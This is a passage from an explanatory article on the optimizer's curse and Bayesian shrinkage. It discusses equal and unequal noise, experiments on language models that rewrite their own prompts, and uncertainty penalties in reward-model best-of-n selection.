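Alignment researchers who didn't know the older literature missed its main remedy, the Bayesian correction that Smith and Winkler proposed, which statisticians call shrinkage. The forum post *The Optimizer’s Curse and How to Beat It* explained it to LessWrong readers in 2011, six years before Garrabrant's taxonomy. Shrinkage gives a better estimate of the chosen option's value. Whether it also leads to a better choice depends mostly on whether some options' estimates are noisier than others.

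### Equal noise

Shrinkage replaces each score with its posterior mean, the goal value to expect given the score and the prior. Suppose the prior is normal with mean μ and standard deviation τ, and the noise in option i's score $x_i$ is normal with standard deviation $s_i$. The posterior mean is then

$$\hat\theta_i = \mu + b_i\,(x_i - \mu), \qquad b_i = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + s_i^2}$$

$b_i$ is the reliability ratio for option $i$. If every option is equally noisy, $b_i$ is the same for all of them, so the formula moves all the scores towards μ without changing their order. This is why the company in the hiring example could remove its whole overestimate and still hire the same person.

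Coey and Hung (2022) point out in *Empirical Bayes Selection for Value Maximization* that if the noise is normal and equally large for every option, the posterior mean rises with the score under any prior, so the highest-scoring option is still chosen. This fails for heavy-tailed noise. With the Student-t noise described earlier, for instance, a company should prefer an applicant who scored 3 to one who scored 20.

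Shrinkage can also change a decision when one of the options is to do nothing. Hu and Tang study systems that can always keep their current instructions. If μ is the average effect of a proposed rewrite, τ is the spread of those effects and the measurement errors are independent, the system should adopt the top-scoring rewrite only if its measured gain is above

$$-\mu\,\frac{s^2}{\tau^2}$$

Rewrites after the first round lowered one small model's accuracy by an estimated 9.4 points on average, with a spread of 7.1 points. A test with 16 questions might have a standard error of about 8 points, which puts the threshold at nearly 12 points. With 256 questions, the standard error would be about 2 points and the threshold less than 1.

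### Unequal noise

Each good action among Yudkowsky's ten is worth $10, and the noise in its estimate has a standard deviation of $2. Each bad action loses $20, and the noise has a standard deviation of $100. Yudkowsky didn't specify a prior, so this example uses one with a mean of $0 and a standard deviation of $20. The table shows what happens to an estimate of each kind.

| Standard deviation of the noise | Estimate | Share kept | After shrinkage |
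|---|---|---|---|
| $2 | $10 | 99% | $9.90 |
| $100 | $100 | 3.8% | $3.85 |

The larger estimate is now the smaller one. A noisy estimate would have to exceed $257 to beat a precise estimate of $10.

Someone who chooses by the raw estimates usually picks a losing action and loses $17 on average. If they shrink the estimates using this prior, they pick a losing action only about once in 300 times and gain $9.90 on average, so the older correction improves the choice here as well as the estimate.

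Noise levels often differ because some options get more testing than others. *SAGE* (2026), which describes a method for improving language-model prompts, shrinks each measured improvement according to its own standard error. In its data, the true effects of the versions had an estimated standard deviation of 1.88 percentage points, while the average standard error was 3.05 points. For a version with that standard error, only about 28 percent of its measured lead over the average version should be real.

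### Language models that rewrite their own instructions

Hu and Tang's experiments, from October 2026, are a good test of these corrections because they measured both the reported gains and the real ones. In each round, a Qwen model received its current instructions and four questions it had answered wrongly, then wrote four new versions of the instructions. The system scored these versions on a small set of test questions, which it reused in every round. Under the simplest rule, greedy acceptance, it adopted the top-scoring version whenever that version beat the current one. Hu and Tang measured real accuracy on 600 other questions that played no part in these decisions.

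The main study, planned in writing before it began, covered four combinations of model and task. The tasks were sorting questions by the type of answer they need (TREC), sorting messages from bank customers (Banking77) and solving school math problems (GSM8K). Each rule was run eight times on each combination. Under greedy acceptance with 16 test questions, the final instructions' test score was on average 13 to 20 points above their held-out accuracy, depending on the combination. With 256 questions, the gap was 1 to 5 points.

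Shrinkage corrected the estimates well. In separate runs, Hu and Tang also scored every rewrite on the held-out questions. They estimated the reliability ratio from the system's records by comparing the variation in the rewrites' scores with the variation expected by chance. With 16 test questions, the winners' average measured lead over the other rewrites in their round differed from their real lead by 5.0 points before shrinkage and by at most 0.6 points after it.

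The choice of rewrite stayed the same because they modelled all four rewrites in a round as equally noisy. Only the decision to adopt it could change, and they tried two stricter rules for that. Under a Bayesian rule, they adopted the winner only if its posterior mean gain was positive, using a prior from earlier runs. Under a confirmation split, they chose a winner on half of the test questions and adopted it only if it also beat the current instructions on the other half.

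Neither rule helped over whole runs. The table shows each rule's gain in real accuracy minus the gain from greedy acceptance, in points, with 16 test questions.

| Model and task | Bayesian rule | Confirmation split |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters, TREC | −1.3 | +2.1 |
| 1.5 billion parameters, Banking77 | +1.1 | −1.7 |
| 7 billion parameters, TREC | −2.5 | −6.4 |
| 1.5 billion parameters, GSM8K | −5.7 | −0.4 |
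| All runs | −2.1 | −1.6 |

The overall differences could be due to chance. Only two of the individual results, −5.7 and −6.4, were statistically significant. But the 95 percent confidence interval for the Bayesian rule's overall effect ran from −4.3 to 0.1, so a substantial benefit is unlikely.

The same Bayesian rule had looked useful in tests of one decision at a time on fresh questions. With 16 questions, each decision was worth 0.77 points more than under greedy acceptance. The rule did better because most rewrites were harmful and it adopted one in only 8 percent of decisions, compared with 44 percent under greedy acceptance. Of the rewrites it adopted, 59 percent were harmful, almost the same share as under greedy acceptance.

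Reusing the questions may explain why this advantage disappeared. The current instructions were chosen partly through luck on the same 16 questions, so a new rewrite has to beat an inflated score. Greedy acceptance is therefore already strict, and a stricter rule may reject real improvements. Hu and Tang think this is possible but didn't isolate it as the cause. It fits the result of one small experiment with 64 questions, in which they drew new questions every round. Greedy acceptance then adopted about twice as many rewrites as it did with reused questions, but real accuracy rose by 14.4 points instead of 21.3.

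Testing on more questions helped more than changing the acceptance rule. With 256 questions instead of 16, greedy acceptance's real gain on TREC rose from 13.7 to 24.2 points for the smaller model and from 14.0 to 20.4 for the larger one. GSM8K showed no clear improvement. As the normal model predicts, a less noisy proxy reduces the shortfall, but reducing the noise here took 16 times as many evaluations.

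Hu and Tang also compared ways of reporting a system's total gain. They pooled the 16-question runs from all the rules and checked the reported gains against held-out accuracy.

| How the gain is measured | Average error | Typical size of the error |
|---|---|---|
| The system's own test scores | +10.8 points | 15.5 points |
| The same scores after shrinkage | +0.7 points | 10.7 points |
| 64 questions never used for selection | 0.0 points | 5.7 points |

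Shrinkage removed nearly all of the average error, but partly because it corrected too much on TREC and too little on the other two tasks, and these errors cancelled out. The 64 new questions are a second proxy of the kind Garrabrant recommended. Testing the first and latest instructions on them took 128 evaluations, a tenth of the number the system had used to score rewrites. So for this purpose, advice already in the taxonomy post worked better than shrinkage.

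### Penalizing unfamiliar responses

*From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, April 2026) presents a correction for best-of-n that changes which response is chosen. It subtracts a penalty from each response's reward-model score, and the penalty is larger for responses that look unfamiliar to the reward model.

To measure unfamiliarity, they train a second network to predict the reward model's internal features, the numbers it computes partway through reading a response. They train this predictor on ordinary responses, so it should predict poorly when a response is unusual. If $\hat r(y)$ is the reward model's score for response y and $\alpha(y)$ is the squared prediction error, best-of-n picks the response with the highest

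$$\hat r(y) - \lambda\,\alpha(y)$$

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. As with shrinkage, the ranking changes only if the uncertainty differs between responses, because subtracting the same amount from every score leaves the order alone. But shrinkage moves an uncertain score towards the average, while this penalty always lowers it. An uncertain response with a below-average score would move up under shrinkage and down under the penalty.

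They had a 3-billion-parameter Llama model write up to 512 responses per problem and counted how often the selected answer was correct. They trained the predictor only on responses to GSM8K problems, but also tested it on harder math problems (MATH-500) and a varied set of reasoning tasks (BigBench-Hard). Each cell in the table gives the highest accuracy at any number of responses n, followed by the accuracy at n = 512.

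| Task | Reward alone | Penalty alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3%, 71.5% | 81.3%, 80.3% | 82.6%, 81.1% |
| MATH-500 | 11.5%, 8.5% | 13.6%, 11.9% | 12.3%, 10.1% |
| BigBench-Hard | 17.3%, 1.7% | 22.9%, 22.1% | 18.5%, 11.0% |

The penalty prevented most of the decline on GSM8K. On the other two tasks, ignoring the reward model's score and picking the most familiar response gave the best results. The method therefore helped partly by reducing the influence of a reward model that was bad at those tasks.

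Some of the improvement on GSM8K may also have come from the penalty detecting bad formatting rather than bad reasoning. The GSM8K instructions asked for the final answer in a particular format. In one example, the reward model ranked a response first out of 1,000, although the response gave the wrong answer and ignored the format. The penalty moved it down to 996th. Yu and colleagues write that picking by the penalty alone at least filters out badly formatted answers.

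The strength of the penalty mattered, but it didn't need precise tuning. In a test on GSM8K, the weight on the penalty ranged from 0, where only the reward counted, to 1, where only the penalty did. Accuracy at n = 512 was 71.2 percent with a weight of 0, 76.0 percent with 0.4, 81.0 percent with 0.8 and 79.8 percent with 1. When the predictor learned to match a random network instead of the reward model's features, accuracy never rose above 74.9 percent.

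They also prove that the penalty improves best-of-n in a simplified setting. Each response is a list of normally distributed features, and both the true reward and the reward model's score are weighted sums of them. The true reward depends on only a few features. The reward model weights those correctly but also gives weight to irrelevant ones. The proof assumes that the relevant and irrelevant features are independent. The predictor's training data contains no variation in the irrelevant features, so its error on a new response reflects how strongly that response displays them.

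This is the normal model again, because the score is the true reward plus independent normal noise. The formula for ordinary best-of-n gives the fraction √r of the possible improvement. With the penalty, that fraction approaches 1 as n grows. The score alone can't separate the true reward from the noise, but the predictor's error gives extra information about how large each response's noise might be.

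The proof doesn't explain the decline seen in the experiments, since in the normal model ordinary best-of-n keeps improving as n grows. It also assumes that the predictor's training data lacks the misleading features found in the candidates, but in the experiments the same language model wrote both the training data and the candidates. The experiments are better evidence for the method than the proof is, although they cover only best-of-n with one small language model.

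### Where the prior and the noise estimates come from

Yudkowsky's objection about flawed priors and noise estimates is serious in the example of the ten actions. If the prior's mean is $15 instead of $0, shrinkage pulls the noisy estimates towards $15, which is more than the $10 that the good actions are worth. The decision-maker then picks a losing action about 98 percent of the time, which is worse than with no correction. If the prior's standard deviation is more than about $33, a noisy estimate of $100 again beats a precise estimate of $10. If the decision-maker thinks the noise has a standard deviation of $20 when it is really $100, the estimate of $100 shrinks only to $50.

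*The Significance Filter, the Winner's Curse and the Need to Shrink* (2020) argues that shrinkage is necessary to reduce the bias from focusing on interesting results, but notes that the Bayesian approach relies on a correct prior.

One reply is that the prior can be estimated from data. A company that has run thousands of experiments can use them to estimate how large the true effects usually are, an approach called empirical Bayes. Coey and Hung prove that choosing well this way is easier than estimating well. If the error in the estimated prior is of size ε, the loss from using it to choose is of order ε². A slightly wrong prior changes the decision only for options near the cutoff, and those mistakes lose little because the options on either side of the cutoff are almost equally good. With a simple family of priors, 100 times as many options would typically make the error in the prior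 10 times smaller and the loss 100 times smaller.

They checked this with simulations based on 4,677 tests of headlines and images from the website Upworthy. They fitted a prior to the results, treated it as the truth, and simulated choosing the top 10 percent of experiments. The loss fell at the predicted rate.

The proof's conditions matter for alignment. It covers choosing a fixed share of the options, such as the top tenth, rather than the single best of a growing number. It assumes unbiased normal noise whose size is known for each option, and true values that are unrelated to the size of the noise. Yudkowsky's ten actions don't meet the last condition, because the worst actions are also the noisiest.

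Another reply is to shrink in a way that does less damage if the prior is wrong. Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, propose this for product experiments at Meta. They estimate the spread of the prior from past experiments, then widen it for any experiment with a very large measured effect. In effect, they replace the prior variance τ² with

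$$\frac{x_i^2 + \tau^2}{4}$$

The correction shrinks toward zero as an estimate gets more extreme, so it barely changes the estimates for real breakthroughs. In simulations, the correction reduced bias more than existing methods did, even when important assumptions were false.

But it would be a poor choice for Yudkowsky's actions. With the original prior, the noisy estimate of $100 shrinks only to $20.60, while the precise estimate of $10 becomes $9.70, so the noisy action ranks first again. Mudd and colleagues effectively assume that true effects have heavier tails than the measurement errors, so a huge result is probably real. Someone who fears that a reward model's highest scores are mostly errors would want to assume that the errors have the heavier tails.

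Hu and Tang found that getting the prior right was hard even in a small system. Their Bayesian rule did worst on GSM8K, where the prior came from a single earlier run. An earlier version, which estimated its prior from the few rewrites it had already seen, ended 6.2 points below greedy acceptance in one setting. They attribute this to an unreliable estimate of how much the rewrites' true effects varied. In tests of single decisions, a prior from a different model on the same task still helped when there were few test questions. With a prior from a different task, the rule still avoided greedy acceptance's losses but did no better than an ordinary significance test.

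Reward models are harder to correct because their errors can persist no matter how many responses they score. Estimating those errors requires human judgments or another measure of the goal, especially for the rare responses that strong selection favors. Yu and colleagues penalize unfamiliar responses instead of estimating the errors. This can work when the overrated responses are the unfamiliar ones, but it doesn't protect against an error that is common in ordinary responses, such as scoring longer answers too highly.
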